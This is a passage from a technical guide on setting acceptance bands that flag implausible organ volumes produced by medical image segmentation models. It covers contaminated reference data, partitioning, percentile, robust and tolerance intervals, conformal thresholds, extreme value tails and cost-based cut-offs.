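Even after filtering, some failures will remain among the past outputs, and they do the most harm at the edges of the band. Suppose that 2% of past liver outlines are collapsed masks with almost no volume, that correct volumes are normally distributed, and that the developers set the lower edge at the 2.5th percentile of all past outputs. The collapsed masks fill the lowest 2%, so correct outlines below the edge make up only 0.5% of all outputs, or 0.51% of correct outlines (0.005/0.98). The edge therefore lies 2.57 standard deviations below the mean correct volume, instead of the 1.96 it would be without the collapsed masks.

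The table applies this to the assumed liver volumes from the previous section, with a mean of 1,500 ml and a standard deviation of 300 ml. The last column gives the share of partly collapsed outlines, each missing 750 ml, that fall below the edge.

| Collapsed masks among past outputs | Lower edge in standard deviations | Lower edge in ml | Partly collapsed outlines caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | −1.96 | 912 | 71% |
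| 1% | −2.17 | 850 | 63% |
| 2% | −2.57 | 729 | 47% |
| 2.4% | −3.08 | 575 | 28% |

Above 2.5% contamination, the band's edge lies among the collapsed masks and the monitor starts to accept them. The false-alarm rate falls as contamination rises, so a developer who watches only false alarms will think the monitor is improving.

One remedy is to inspect the extreme values by hand. Mathewlynn and colleagues calculated limits for each day of gestation from the middle half of that day's volumes, and two of them reviewed every scan outside the limits. They discarded a scan only if the image was too poor to show the true edge of the placenta, never for its volume alone. This removed 15 scans. Two of the 15 women (13.3%) had a history of pre-eclampsia, compared with 1.6% of the women who remained. Mathewlynn and colleagues think this difference is probably due to chance, given the small numbers.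 The review could have removed some genuinely unusual placentas, but even if all 15 scans had been correct volumes at the low end, removing them would have moved the 2.5th percentile by less than a tenth of a standard deviation.

Another remedy is to ignore the extremes and estimate the distribution from its centre. The Bhattacharya method, one of the older techniques that Jones and colleagues review, sorts the values into bins of equal width *h* and compares the counts in neighbouring bins. For a normal distribution with mean *μ* and standard deviation *σ*,

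ln(*n*ᵢ₊₁ / *n*ᵢ) ≈ −(*h*/*σ*²) (*x*ᵢ + *h*/2 − *μ*),

where *n*ᵢ is the count in bin *i* and *x*ᵢ its midpoint. Plotted against *x*ᵢ, these logarithms form a straight line, whose slope gives *σ* and whose zero crossing gives *μ*. Analysts usually fit the line to four to six bins. Collapsed masks near zero volume do not affect the bins around 1,500 ml, so they leave the line unchanged. The result does depend on the analyst's choice of bins, and the method assumes that correct values are normally distributed, if necessary after a transformation such as taking logarithms. It also needs a centre made up almost entirely of correct outputs. If a model often leaks by a moderate amount, its failures lie among the correct values and no method of this kind can separate them.

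No cleaning method removes an error that affects all outputs equally, such as a gallbladder routinely included in the liver.

### When the image is at fault

An extreme value can come from an unusual body, a mistake by the model, or an image that leaves out the organ. Ernsting and colleagues ran their network on scans of 34,412 men in UK Biobank, and for some of them it returned a volume of zero. When they reviewed these cases by hand, they found that the organ was missing from the image every time, so the network was right to outline nothing. UK Biobank scans the body in overlapping slabs, and either the positioning of a slab or an error in merging two slabs had left the organ out.

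Such cases can be common enough to distort a band. Of the 2,282 men with a second scan, 81 had a zero volume in at least one session. If no man had a zero in both, zeros make up 1.8% of the scans, close to the 2% in the contamination example. Developers who used these outputs without review would set the lower edge far too low, even though the network made no mistake on those scans.

The zeros do not belong in the reference population for organ volume, because they do not measure anyone's organ. Flagging these scans is still useful, since a volume of zero would corrupt any later analysis, but the remedy is to repeat the merging or the scan, because retraining the network would not help. Developers who review extreme values should therefore record the cause of each one as well as whether to exclude it. They should also check small nonzero volumes, because a scan that cuts off half the organ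 gives a volume that is harder to notice than a zero.

### Partitions and their price

A reference population often contains groups with different typical values. Suppose that the assumed liver volumes come from equal numbers of men and women, with means of 1,650 and 1,350 ml and a standard deviation of 260 ml within each sex. The common band still runs from about 912 to 2,088 ml. About 4.6% of correct outlines of women's livers fall below its lower edge, but only 0.2% of men's do. When 750 ml is missing from the outline, the monitor flags 88% of women's outlines but only 52% of men's, or about 70% overall. With a separate band for each sex, it flags 82% in both groups.

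Laboratories have formal rules for when to split a group. Jones and colleagues list three alternative criteria: one subgroup's standard deviation is more than 1.5 times the other's, the *z* statistic for the difference between the subgroups exceeds 3, or more than 4.1% of a subgroup lies beyond a common limit that should exclude 2.5%. *Defining new reference intervals for serum free light chains* also splits a group if less than 0.9% of a subgroup lies beyond that limit. The liver example meets both the 4.1% and the 0.9% criteria.

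Partitioning requires a larger sample, since each partition needs its own 120 people. *Establishment of dry-chemistry-based reference intervals of routine liver function tests*, a study in Nepal, needed at least 240 people for two sexes and planned for 272. Partitioning by age can require many more. *Division of Myocardial Enzyme Reference Intervals* was a Chinese study of heart enzymes in children aged 1 to 17. The ages at which the values would change were not known in advance, so the study aimed to recruit more than 120 children of each sex for every year of age. That comes to at least 4,080 children, and recruitment took 16 months.

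The placental scans cover 21 days of gestation, so the 2,547 pregnancies average 121 per day. That would just satisfy the guideline if the scans had been spread evenly, but few women were scanned on the earliest and latest days. Daily limits were adequate for deciding which scans to review, but Mathewlynn and colleagues did not use them for the final charts.

*OpenBrain* has the same difficulty with many more partitions. The collection contains automatic outlines for 35,838 brain scans from 607 public datasets. One of its seven quality checks counts how many of 96 brain regions have a volume outside the limits for their dataset. The limits come from the automatic outlines themselves, so the reference population consists of past outputs. If a dataset has fewer than 30 scans, the check uses limits from all datasets pooled.

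The fallback applied to 296 of the 607 datasets, although these contain only 4,351 scans, or 12.1% of the total. It also appears to affect the results, since the collection's highest confidence category contains 32.7% of the scans with pooled limits but 23.9% of those with limits from their own dataset. Pooled limits have to cover differences between datasets, so they may be wider and lead to fewer outliers. The scans from small datasets may also be better, and the published shares are not enough to distinguish between these explanations. *OpenBrain* records which limits apply to each scan, so users can recalibrate the pooled group or leave it out.

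Thirty is a low minimum. Little and colleagues use the same number to decide when a new site has enough healthy controls for its own standard deviation. They note that with 30 people, the estimate has a 55% chance of being within 10% of the true value and a 95% chance of being within 25%. A 25% error is serious for a monitor, because a band meant to flag 5% of correct outputs would flag about 14% if the estimate were 25% too small and 1.4% if it were 25% too large.

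Partitioning by site can also hide failures. Suppose one hospital's files give the wrong spacing between slices, making every organ volume 20% too small. Limits set from that hospital's own outputs will also be 20% too low, so the monitor will accept all the incorrect volumes. Limits pooled across hospitals would flag more of these outlines than usual, which could alert someone to the problem.

Acceptance bands set by age and sex would also need a fallback for scans that lack either value. In the *OpenBrain* collection, age is missing for 36% of scans and sex for 27%.

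### Adjusting for age and sex instead

Instead of dividing people into groups, developers can use regression to predict the value expected for each person. The monitor then checks the difference from that prediction:

*z* = (observed value − value expected for age and sex) / residual standard deviation.

The residual standard deviation is the spread that remains after the regression accounts for age and sex. Suppose it is 240 ml for liver volume and the model outlines a liver of 1,050 ml. For a man of 40 with an expected volume of 1,700 ml, *z* is −2.7, well outside a 95% band. For a woman of 80 with an expected volume of 1,250 ml, *z* is only −0.8. The common band from 912 to 2,088 ml would accept both outlines.

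Jiang, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *LoV3D*, use this formula to check a model that writes reports on brain scans. For each of several brain regions, they fit

expected volume = *α* + *β*₁ × age + *β*₂ × (1 if male, otherwise 0)

to people with normal cognition in the training data. They then label a region as mildly shrunken if *z* is −0.5 or lower and severely shrunken from −1.5. Developers of a plausibility-range monitor could reuse the regression but not these cut-offs, which grade signs of disease. If *z* is normally distributed, 31% of healthy people have a value below −0.5. The choice of healthy people also matters here, because accurate outlines of brains with dementia would often have low *z* values.

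Regression needs fewer people than fine partitions because people of 69 and 71 help determine the expected value at 70. But it relies on assumptions about the shape of the relationship. The formula used by Jiang and colleagues assumes that volume changes by the same amount with each year of age, that this change is the same for both sexes, and that the spread is the same at every age. If the true spread among old people is 300 ml and the monitor uses 240 ml, a band meant to flag 5% of correct outlines in that group will flag about 12%.

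The placental charts avoid some of these assumptions with the *LMS method*, which lets the median, spread and skew all change smoothly with gestational age. For a volume *V*,

*z* = ((*V*/*M*)ᴸ − 1) / (*L* × *S*),

where *M* is the median at that age, *S* the relative spread and *L* a correction for skew. When *L* is 1, this is the ordinary *z*-score with a standard deviation of *M* × *S*. The chart for gestational age uses this form, while a second chart, for the length of the fetus, uses a more flexible distribution. The fitted percentiles agreed with the observed ones to within half a percentage point, although this comparison used the same pregnancies as the fitting. At the earliest and latest days, the curves still rest on few scans.

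A covariate can also hide the failure the monitor should find. Jiang and colleagues first divide each region's volume by the volume inside the skull to correct for head size. If the file gives the wrong slice spacing, both volumes are wrong by the same factor, so their ratio does not change. Including the site in the regression, as Little and colleagues do, has the same drawback as site partitions, because the model may treat a scanner's constant error as a normal difference between sites. Age and sex from the patient's record are safer, since a faulty outline cannot alter them.

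## Calculating the edges of the band

Developers calculate the lower and upper edges of the acceptance band from the cleaned reference values. These values can be raw measurements, such as organ masses in grams, or *z*-scores that already account for age and sex. The band's *coverage* is the share of correct outputs that fall inside it, and the false-alarm rate is the share that fall outside. Most of the examples below aim for a false-alarm rate of 5% or 1%. Choosing the rate is a separate decision that depends on the consequences of a flag.

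A hypothetical example shows how much the choice of method matters. Suppose that the correct masses of an organ are *log-normal* (their logarithms are normally distributed), with a median of 150 g and a standard deviation of 0.35 in the natural logarithms. The distribution is skewed, with a longer tail on the heavy side, and its central 95% runs from 76 to 298 g. Suppose also, for now, that the reference population is so large that sampling error is negligible, so any fault in a band comes from the method.

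### Mean and standard deviation

The most familiar band is

mean ± *k* × SD,

where SD is the standard deviation of the reference values. If the values are normally distributed, *k* = 1.96 covers 95% of them and *k* = 2.58 covers 99%. Without that assumption the formula promises much less. Chebyshev's inequality, which holds for any distribution with a finite standard deviation, guarantees only 74% coverage for *k* = 1.96.

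The organ masses have a mean of 159 g and a standard deviation of 58 g, so the band runs from 47 to 272 g. It flags 4.5% of correct outlines, close to the intended 5%, but nearly all of these false alarms are heavy organs. Only 0.04% of correct masses lie below 47 g, instead of the intended 2.5%, so the lower edge is far too low. A developer who checks only the total false-alarm rate will miss this, and the monitor will accept a collapsed mask of 50 g.

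The remedy is to calculate the band from the logarithms of the masses and then convert the edges back to grams:

exp(mean of logs ± *k* × SD of logs).

For the assumed organ this gives 150 × exp(±1.96 × 0.35), or 76 to 298 g, which is exactly the central 95%. The limits are now the median divided and multiplied by about 2, instead of the median minus and plus the same number of grams. The R package described in *Normal Tolerance Interval Procedures in the tolerance Package* (Young, 2017) has an option that takes logarithms, calculates normal limits and transforms them back. Little and colleagues took logarithms of all their brain measurements before fitting their reference model, so that they could treat thicknesses and areas in the same way.

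Logarithms suit quantities that are always positive and vary by a percentage, such as masses and volumes, but not quantities that can be negative, such as the height of a box above or below the road. Zero has no logarithm, so the monitor should flag an empty outline before doing the calculation. Otherwise, the program may stop with an error or skip the check.

### Percentiles and Tukey fences

Percentiles avoid any assumption about the shape of the distribution. The developers sort the *n* reference values from smallest to largest and, for a 95% band, use the values at positions

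0.025 × (*n* + 1) and 0.975 × (*n* + 1).

With 119 values sorted by size, the edges of the band are the 3rd and the 117th. Taking logarithms selects the same values because it leaves their order unchanged. In a very large sample of organ masses, the edges are again 76 and 298 g. In a small sample, they are unstable because each edge depends on a few extreme values.

*Tukey fences* start from the middle of the data instead. If Q1 and Q3 are the quartiles, the values with a quarter of the data below and above them respectively, the fences are

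Q1 − 1.5 × (Q3 − Q1) and Q3 + 1.5 × (Q3 − Q1).

Tukey's fences set the edges of the band 1.5 interquartile ranges below the first quartile and above the third. The statistician John Tukey proposed them for picking out points that deserve a second look, so they have no adjustable coverage target. If correct outputs are normally distributed, the fences lie 2.7 standard deviations from the mean and flag 0.7% of those outputs. For other distributions, they don't guarantee any particular false-alarm rate.

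Quartiles of 118 and 190 g give fences of 11 and 297 g. If the developers calculate from the logarithms instead, the fences are 58 and 386 g. The table compares the four bands. Its last column is calculated for a fault that removes two-thirds of the organ from the outline, whatever the organ's size.

| Method | Band | Correct outlines flagged | Which collapsed masks of 70, 50, 30 and 10 g pass | Outlines missing two-thirds flagged |
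|---|---|---|---|---|
| Percentiles, or mean ± 1.96 SD of logs | 76–298 g | 5.0% | None | 88% |
| Mean ± 1.96 SD in grams | 47–272 g | 4.5% | 70 and 50 g | 42% |
| Tukey fences in grams | 11–297 g | 2.5% | 70, 50 and 30 g | Almost none |
| Tukey fences on logs | 58–386 g | 0.7% | 70 g | 67% |

The fences on the log scale raise fewer false alarms than the fences in grams and catch far more collapsed masks, but they accept leaks up to 386 g. All the false alarms from the fences in grams are on heavy organs. With slightly more variation, their lower fence would be negative and even an empty mask would pass. This happens when Q3 is more than five-thirds of Q1, which for a log-normal quantity means a log standard deviation above 0.38.

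*OpenBrain* applies Tukey fences to raw region volumes, counted in voxels (the small cubes that make up a 3D image). Using raw volumes does less harm where volumes vary little. With a log standard deviation of 0.12, the lower fence would be at 68% of the median on the raw scale and 72% on the log scale. A possibly more important detail is *OpenBrain*'s general rule that calculations for individual regions ignore any region with fewer than 50 voxels. The formula for the volume check does not include this rule, but if the rule applies there, a region that has almost vanished never counts as an outlier.

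### Thresholds based on the median

The mean and standard deviation are sensitive to failures that remain in the reference data, and logarithms can make this worse. Suppose 2% of the organ outlines have collapsed to 1 g. On the log scale, these outlines are 14 standard deviations below the median, and they widen the band based on the mean and standard deviation from 76–298 g to 29–629 g.

The *median absolute deviation*, or MAD, is a more robust measure of spread. To calculate it, the developers find the median, take the distance of each value from it, and find the median of those distances. The band is then

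median ± *k* × 1.4826 × MAD.

The factor 1.4826 makes the scaled MAD equal to the standard deviation when the values are normally distributed, so *k* has its usual meaning. Calculated from the logarithms of the same contaminated masses, this band runs from 74 to 300 g, which is almost what it would be without the collapsed masks. Tukey fences are robust for a similar reason, although the MAD tolerates more contamination. Bad values can shift a quartile arbitrarily far once they make up a quarter of the data, but they must make up half to do the same to the median or the MAD.

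Developers still need to take logarithms first, because the median-based band is robust to failures but does not correct for skew. Calculated in grams with *k* = 1.96, the band runs from 49 to 251 g and flags 7% of correct outlines even without any contamination. Nearly all of the flagged outlines are of heavy organs.

Anyone who sets a band in median absolute deviations (MADs) also needs to state whether they used the scaling factor. Little and colleagues removed scans whose residuals, the differences from the model's expected values, were more than five MADs out. Without the factor, five MADs equal 3.4 standard deviations for normally distributed values, and the rule removes about 1 in 1,300 of them. With the factor, which R's built-in function includes by default, five MADs equal five standard deviations, and the rule removes fewer than 1 in a million.

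Kofler, Ezhov and colleagues (2021), in *Robust, Primitive, and Unsupervised Quality Estimation for Segmentation Ensembles*, used a median-based threshold with only one edge. Five algorithms outlined brain tumours on 68 MRI scans, and a majority vote combined the five outlines of each scan. The method then measured how well each algorithm's outline agreed with the combined one, using the Dice score and the Hausdorff distance, which is the largest gap between two outlines. It raised a flag wherever agreement was worse than

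median − *c* × MAD,

so a scan could collect up to ten flags. An infinite or undefined value, which an empty outline can produce, also raised a flag.

Setting *c* to 0 flags about half of the scans on each measure, however good the outlines are. With *c* = 0.1, nine of the 68 scans had no flags and eight had all ten. With *c* = 3, 37 scans had no flags and none had more than seven. If agreement were normally distributed, each threshold at *c* = 3 would flag about 2% of scans, and at most about 22% of scans would have any flags. But 31 scans (46%) had at least one, so some scans had much poorer agreement than a normal distribution would predict. Developers cannot predict the flag rate from a multiple of the MAD unless they know the shape of the distribution.

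Scans with more flags still tended to have less accurate combined outlines, with a correlation of −0.77 at *c* = 0.1 and −0.65 at *c* = 3. The thresholds came from the same 68 scans they were applied to, good and bad together, so they rank scans within a batch but do not provide a known false-alarm rate for correct outlines.

### Coverage on average and coverage with confidence

Real reference populations are limited, and a band calculated from 30 patients will differ from one calculated from another 30. Developers can ask for two different guarantees. A band may cover 95% of correct outputs *on average* over all the samples they might have drawn. Or it may cover *at least* 95% with a stated confidence, such as 95%, that their particular sample has not produced too narrow a band. Statisticians call the band in the second case a *tolerance interval*. (Some older texts use the term for both.)

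Proschan, in *Confidence and Tolerance Intervals for the Normal Distribution*, a 1952 report for the US National Bureau of Standards, compares the two for normally distributed values. For 95% coverage on average, the multiplier in mean ± *k* × SD is

*k* = *t* × √(1 + 1/*n*),

where *t* is the 97.5th percentile of Student's *t* distribution with *n* − 1 degrees of freedom. With *n* = 30 this gives 2.079 instead of 1.96. In Proschan's example, 30 batteries with a mean of 7.52 volts and a standard deviation of 0.90 give limits of 5.65 and 9.39 volts.

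If a hundred hospitals each calculated a band this way from 30 patients of their own, the average coverage would be 95%, but about 40 of the bands would cover less. A tolerance interval with 95% confidence would reduce that number to about five. The exact multiplier for it requires numerical integration. Howe's approximation is almost exact, and NCSS's *Tolerance Intervals*, a chapter in the documentation of a statistics program, gives it with a later correction:

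*k* = *z* × √(1 + 1/*n*) × √((*n* − 1)/*χ*²) × √(1 + (*n* − 3 − *χ*²)/(2(*n* + 1)²)).

Here *z* is 1.96 for 95% coverage, and *χ*² is the 5th percentile of the chi-squared distribution with *n* − 1 degrees of freedom. The first square root allows for error in the mean. The second allows for the chance that the sample's standard deviation is too small, and it accounts for most of the increase. The last is a small correction.

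The table applies both multipliers to the logarithms of the organ masses, assuming each sample's median and log standard deviation equal the true values.

| Reference values | *k* for 95% on average | Band | *k* for at least 95%, with 95% confidence | Band |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 2.079 | 72–311 g | 2.556 | 61–367 g |
| 100 | 1.994 | 75–301 g | 2.234 | 69–328 g |
| Unlimited | 1.960 | 76–298 g | 1.960 | 76–298 g |

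The tolerance interval gives more confidence but flags fewer faulty outlines. With 30 reference values, it flags 72% of the outlines that are missing two-thirds of the organ, while the band for average coverage flags 86%. With 100 values, the figures are 82% and 87%. A hospital that sets one band and keeps it for years has good reason to use the tolerance interval, because it will depend on that one sample the whole time. A manufacturer that sets a separate band at each of several hundred hospitals may care more about the total number of false alarms, for which average coverage is enough.

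A tolerance interval limits only the total share of values outside the band, so nearly all the false alarms could fall on one side. Young describes an *equal-tailed* version, which limits the share beyond each edge separately and is slightly wider. For a sample of 20 nominally one-litre milk containers, the ordinary interval for 90% of containers with 95% confidence is 0.952 to 1.055 litres, and the equal-tailed one is 0.947 to 1.060 litres. If only collapsed masks matter, the developers can use a one-sided limit and avoid false alarms on heavy organs.

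All these multipliers are valid only for normally distributed data. If the developers applied them to masses in grams, the stated confidence would be wrong, and a larger sample would not correct it.

### Using the smallest and largest values

The statistician Samuel Wilks showed in 1941 how to obtain a tolerance interval without assuming a distribution. The simplest version uses the smallest and largest reference values as the edges, so the developers only have to work out how many values they need.

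For any continuous distribution, the shares of the population that lie below each of the *n* values are spread uniformly at random between 0 and 1. These shares divide the line from 0 to 1 into *n* + 1 gaps, and by symmetry the combined length of any two gaps has the same distribution as that of any other two. The band from the minimum to the maximum leaves out the first and last gaps. Its coverage therefore has the same distribution as the second-largest share, which is the length that remains when the two gaps nearest 1 are left out instead.

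The second-largest share is below a target *β* exactly when at least *n* − 1 of the *n* shares are below *β*. The probability of this is

*n* *β*ⁿ⁻¹ (1 − *β*) + *β*ⁿ.

The developers need the smallest *n* that makes this probability 5% or less. For *β* = 0.95, it is 5.2% with 92 values and just under 5.0% with 93, so the minimum and maximum of 93 correct outputs cover at least 95% of the population with 95% confidence. Covering 99% with the same confidence takes 473 values. If only the lower edge matters, the condition is *β*ⁿ ≤ 0.05, and 59 values are enough for 95% coverage and 299 for 99%.

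A band set to cover at least 95% of values with high confidence is usually wider than it needs to be. With 93 values, its expected coverage is 92/94, or 97.9%. A single collapsed mask among the 93 would also become the lower edge, and the monitor would then accept every mask that is no worse. It is safer to discard the smallest and largest values and use the second smallest and second largest as the edges. This needs 153 values for the same guarantee of 95% coverage, but a single failure at either end no longer sets an edge.

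The same reasoning applies to any two positions in the sorted list. Hulsman (2022) gives the general result in *Distribution-Free Finite-Sample Guarantees and Split Conformal Prediction*. If the edges are the *r*-th and *s*-th smallest values, coverage follows a beta distribution, which describes quantities between 0 and 1, with parameters *s* − *r* and *n* − *s* + *r* + 1. For the percentile band from 119 values, where *r* = 3 and *s* = 117, the parameters are 114 and 6. Average coverage is exactly 95%, but there is a 45% chance that it is lower, and coverage is between about 91% and 98% for the middle 90% of possible samples.

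### Split conformal quantiles

*Split conformal prediction* is a newer way to set thresholds from ranks, and it works for any measure of unusualness. The developers first choose a score that is larger for more unusual outputs. For the organ, it could be the distance between the logarithm of the mass and the logarithm of 150 g. If the score contains anything estimated from data, such as the median or a regression on age, the developers split the reference population, using one part for the estimate and the other to set the threshold.

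They then calculate the scores of the *n* correct outputs in the second part and sort them. For a target false-alarm rate *α*, the threshold is the score at position

⌈(*n* + 1)(1 − *α*)⌉,

where the brackets mean rounding up. With 1,000 scores and a target of 1%, this is the 991st smallest. The monitor flags any new output with a higher score. For the assumed organ, the result would typically be a band from about 61 to 370 g.

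The guarantee assumes *exchangeability*. *Universal distribution of the empirical coverage in split conformal prediction* (Marques, 2023) defines values as exchangeable if reordering them leaves their joint distribution the same. Independent draws from one population satisfy this. If a new correct output is exchangeable with the 1,000 reference outputs, its score is equally likely to take any of the 1,001 possible ranks. The chance that it is no higher than the 991st reference score is therefore 991/1,001, or 99.0%. This argument assumes nothing about the shape of the distribution. Tied scores, which can arise when a program rounds volumes, can only make false alarms rarer.

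Exchangeability fails, and the guarantee no longer holds, when the reference population differs from the one being monitored, when the measuring method changes, or when the reference set is full of repeated frames of the same objects. Weighted versions of the method can allow for some known differences between populations.

Even when exchangeability holds, the conformal guarantee is an average over all correct outputs, so the false-alarm rate could be 0.5% for men and 1.5% for women. The guarantee also doesn't cover how many failures the band catches, which depends on the score the developers choose. Suppose they use the distance from 150 g in grams instead of the distance between logarithms. The false-alarm guarantee is identical, but the long tail of heavy organs now determines the threshold, and the band runs from about −39 to 339 g. Because the lower edge is below zero, a collapsed mask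 can never fall outside the band.

The guarantee also controls only the average coverage over possible reference samples. *Conformal Prediction via Transported Beta Laws* (2026) makes this point and notes that the lower tail of the beta distribution of realised coverage shows how often an unlucky sample produces a poor threshold. For 1,000 scores and a 1% target, Marques's formula gives a beta distribution with parameters 991 and 10. The table shows what this means for a developer's actual false-alarm rate.

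| Reference scores | Position of the threshold | False-alarm rate in the middle 90% of samples |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100th (the largest) | 0.05% to 2.95% |
| 1,000 | 991st | 0.54% to 1.57% |
| 10,000 | 9,901st | 0.84% to 1.17% |

With 1,000 reference scores, there is a 46% chance that the true false-alarm rate is above 1%. If a hospital processes 5,000 correct outlines a month and plans for 50 false alarms, its threshold could easily produce an average of 27 or 78 a month instead. More test data would reveal this error but not reduce it, because the threshold changes only when reference scores are added or replaced.

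*A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) recommends about 1,000 calibration points for most purposes, because a 90% target then usually gives coverage between 88% and 92%. That advice is less suitable for monitors meant to flag rarely. According to *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024), the variance of realised coverage is *α*(1 − *α*)/(*n* + 2) for a false-alarm target *α* and *n* calibration scores. With 1,000 scores, the standard deviation is about a tenth of a 10% target but almost a third of a 1% target. According to Marques, developers need 1,806 scores for a 95% chance of being within one percentage point of a 5% target, and 7,278 to be within half a point.

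Engineers who want confidence that the false-alarm rate stays within a limit, not just that it does so on average, can move the threshold outwards. By Hulsman's rule, setting it at the 996th smallest of 1,000 scores keeps the rate at or below 1% with at least 95% confidence. The average rate is then about 0.5%. This method is the conformal counterpart of a tolerance interval and, like a tolerance interval, lets more failures through.

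### When the edge lies beyond the data

Some monitors need a very low false-alarm rate. If an object detector makes a million correct detections a day, its monitor would raise 10,000 false alarms a day at a rate of 1%, and 1,000 at 0.1%. A sample of a few hundred or a thousand values cannot show where to set the edge of the band for a very low rate.

With 1,000 scores and a target of 0.1%, the conformal threshold is the largest score. The resulting false-alarm rate ranges from 0.005% to 0.3% in the middle 90% of samples. For any target below 1/(*n* + 1), the position in the formula is beyond the end of the list. The threshold is then infinite by convention (Pasche, Lam and Engelke, 2025, *Extreme Conformal Prediction*), so the monitor meets the guarantee only by never flagging anything.

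A normal distribution always gives a finite edge, but in the far tail that edge depends almost entirely on the assumed shape. A histogram that looks roughly normal in the middle is therefore poor evidence for an edge far out in the tail. Suppose the developers want only 0.1% of correct organs above the upper edge and treat the masses in grams as normal. They would set the edge at mean + 3.09 SD, or 337 g, but 1% of correct organs are heavier than that, ten times the target. With the 95% band, the same mistake changed the total false-alarm rate only from 5% to 4.5%.

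Extreme value theory offers a less arbitrary way to extrapolate. For most common distributions, the values above a high threshold *u* approximately follow a *generalised Pareto distribution*, whatever the distribution looks like in the middle. The developers choose *u* so that *m* of the *n* values exceed it and fit a scale *σ* and a shape *ξ* to those *m* values. The edge for a false-alarm rate *α* on that side is

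*u* + (*σ*/*ξ*) × ((*m*/(*nα*))^*ξ* − 1).

A positive *ξ* means a heavy tail, zero a light one, and a negative *ξ* a tail with a definite end point.

For the organ, *u* is the 95th percentile, 267 g, which 50 of 1,000 masses exceed. Without sampling error, the theoretical values at that point are about *σ* = 45.3 g and *ξ* = −0.033, and the formula puts the 0.1% edge at 433 g, compared with a true value of 442 g. About 0.12% of correct organs would exceed the estimate, much closer to the 0.1% target than the 1% from the normal distribution.

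Real fits have sampling error as well. Engelke, Gnecco and Sabourin (2026), in *Extrapolation in Statistical Learning with Extreme Value Theory*, describe the choice of *m* as a trade-off. If *m* is small, the estimates vary widely, and if it is large, the fit includes ordinary values that do not follow the tail's pattern. They also stress that no method can extrapolate without assumptions, because there is no information where there are no data. Fitting a tail assumes that the pattern among the largest observed values continues beyond them. If 1 patient in 5,000 has a disease that triples the organ's mass, a sample of 1,000 reference values will probably include none from such patients, and the fit will not reflect the disease.

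Pasche and colleagues tested fitted tails on simulated data with 1,000 to 10,000 calibration scores and targets from 0.1% down to 0.001%. The fitted edge gave too little coverage when the sample was small and the target was extreme, so they recommend using the upper end of a confidence interval for the edge instead. To reach a total error of 0.1%, the developers can estimate the edge that 0.05% of scores exceed and use the upper limit of its one-sided 99.95% confidence interval, since 0.9995 × 0.9995 is about 0.999.

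The most cautious version of this method met the target in every simulation with ideal starting predictions, but narrowly missed one target when the predictions came from a trained neural network. Its bands were often wider than necessary at the less extreme targets. With 1,000 scores and the most extreme target, the calculation had numerical problems in up to 85% of runs because the tail contained only 50 values. These problems disappeared with 10,000 scores.

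A hard limit is the better choice when physics or anatomy rules out a value. Nobody can live without a liver, so an empty liver outline on a complete abdominal scan is wrong. But the limit must hold for every patient. An empty spleen outline can be correct, because surgeons sometimes remove the spleen.

Fitted tails are useful when no such limit lies near the faults that matter, the false-alarm target is too low for percentiles, and there are at least several thousand reference values. With only 100 or 200 values, developers should not claim a false-alarm rate of 0.1% from any statistical method. They can set a hard limit for impossible outputs, add a percentile or tolerance band with a less strict false-alarm target, and respond more mildly to the band's flags. In the organ example, an empty mask could stop the analysis, while a mask of 70 g, which may be a small but healthy organ, could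 go to a technician for review.

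## Deciding how wide the band should be and what a flag triggers

Laboratory reference intervals cover 95% of a population by convention, not because someone weighed the consequences of errors, and developers can easily carry that figure over to an acceptance band. *Recommendation for the review of biological reference intervals in medical laboratories* (Henny, Vassault and colleagues, 2016) calls the interval "purely descriptive" of its population and distinguishes it from *decision limits*, the values at which a doctor should act. Decision limits come from clinical assessment and sometimes differ greatly from the reference limits. Machine-learning researchers have a similar habit. Ferreira and colleagues list, among the usual measures of a monitor, the share of invalid inputs it rejects when its threshold accepts 95% of valid ones. Using the same figure for every monitor makes them easier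 to compare, but that figure may not suit any of their uses.

Hospital laboratories face this choice when they let software release ordinary results without human review. *National recommendations of the Working Group for Post-analytics* (Rimac, Vlašić Tanasković and colleagues, 2025) lists nine acceptable ways for Croatian laboratories to set the range for automatic release. These include the reference interval, the 5th to 95th percentiles of past results, the limits beyond which a patient needs urgent care, and staff consensus. The resulting ranges can differ greatly in width.

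### Why most flags can be false

If 1% of outputs are failures and the monitor catches 80% of them, it flags 80 failures in every 10,000 outputs. A false-alarm rate of 5% adds 495 false alarms, so precision is only about 14%. At a rate of 0.5%, there are about 50 false alarms and precision is 62%.

Rewriting the earlier formula for precision as odds shows how much the failure rate matters:

real flags : false flags = (*p* / (1 − *p*)) × (*s* / *f*),

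where *p* is the failure rate, *s* the sensitivity and *f* the false-alarm rate. When 1% of outputs fail, the first factor is 1/99. Half the flags can be real only if *s* is 99 times *f*, so a monitor with a false-alarm rate much above 1% cannot reach 50% precision even if it catches every failure.

However, widening the band to reduce false alarms also lowers the sensitivity. The table shows this for the assumed organ from the previous section, whose correct masses are log-normally distributed with a median of 150 g. The figures are again based on an assumed 10,000 outlines and 100 failures, each of which leaves out two-thirds of the organ.

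| Band | False-alarm rate | False alarms | Failures caught | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 76–298 g | 5% | 495 | 88 | 15% |
| 61–370 g | 1% | 99 | 71 | 42% |
| 56–401 g | 0.5% | 50 | 63 | 56% |
| 47–475 g | 0.1% | 10 | 44 | 82% |

Going from the first band to the last removes 485 false alarms and lets 44 more failures through. Whether that is an improvement depends on how harmful a missed failure is compared with a false alarm.

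### Minimising the expected cost

Let *C*ₘ be the cost of missing a failure and *C*ₐ the cost of a false alarm. Suppose an output has the measured value *x*. Let *g*(*x*) be the density of that value among failures, meaning how common values close to *x* are, and *h*(*x*) its density among correct outputs. The probability that the output is a failure is then

*p* *g*(*x*) / (*p* *g*(*x*) + (1 − *p*) *h*(*x*)).

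If the monitor lets the output pass, the expected cost is this probability times *C*ₘ. If it raises a flag, the expected cost is the probability that the output is correct times *C*ₐ. The two probabilities have the same denominator, which cancels, so the monitor should flag the output when

*g*(*x*) × *p* × *C*ₘ > *h*(*x*) × (1 − *p*) × *C*ₐ.

Choosing the action with the lower expected loss for every value of *x* also minimizes the expected loss overall. *C*ₘ is how much worse it is to miss a failure than to catch it, and *C*ₐ is how much worse it is to flag a correct output than to pass it.

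With the failure rate again at 1%, the rule's lower edge for the organ depends strongly on the ratio of the two costs.

| Cost of a miss, in false alarms | Lower edge | False-alarm rate | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 62 g | 0.6% | 73% |
| 20 | 72 g | 1.9% | 86% |
| 100 | 87 g | 5.9% | 94% |
| 1,000 | 112 g | 20% | 99% |

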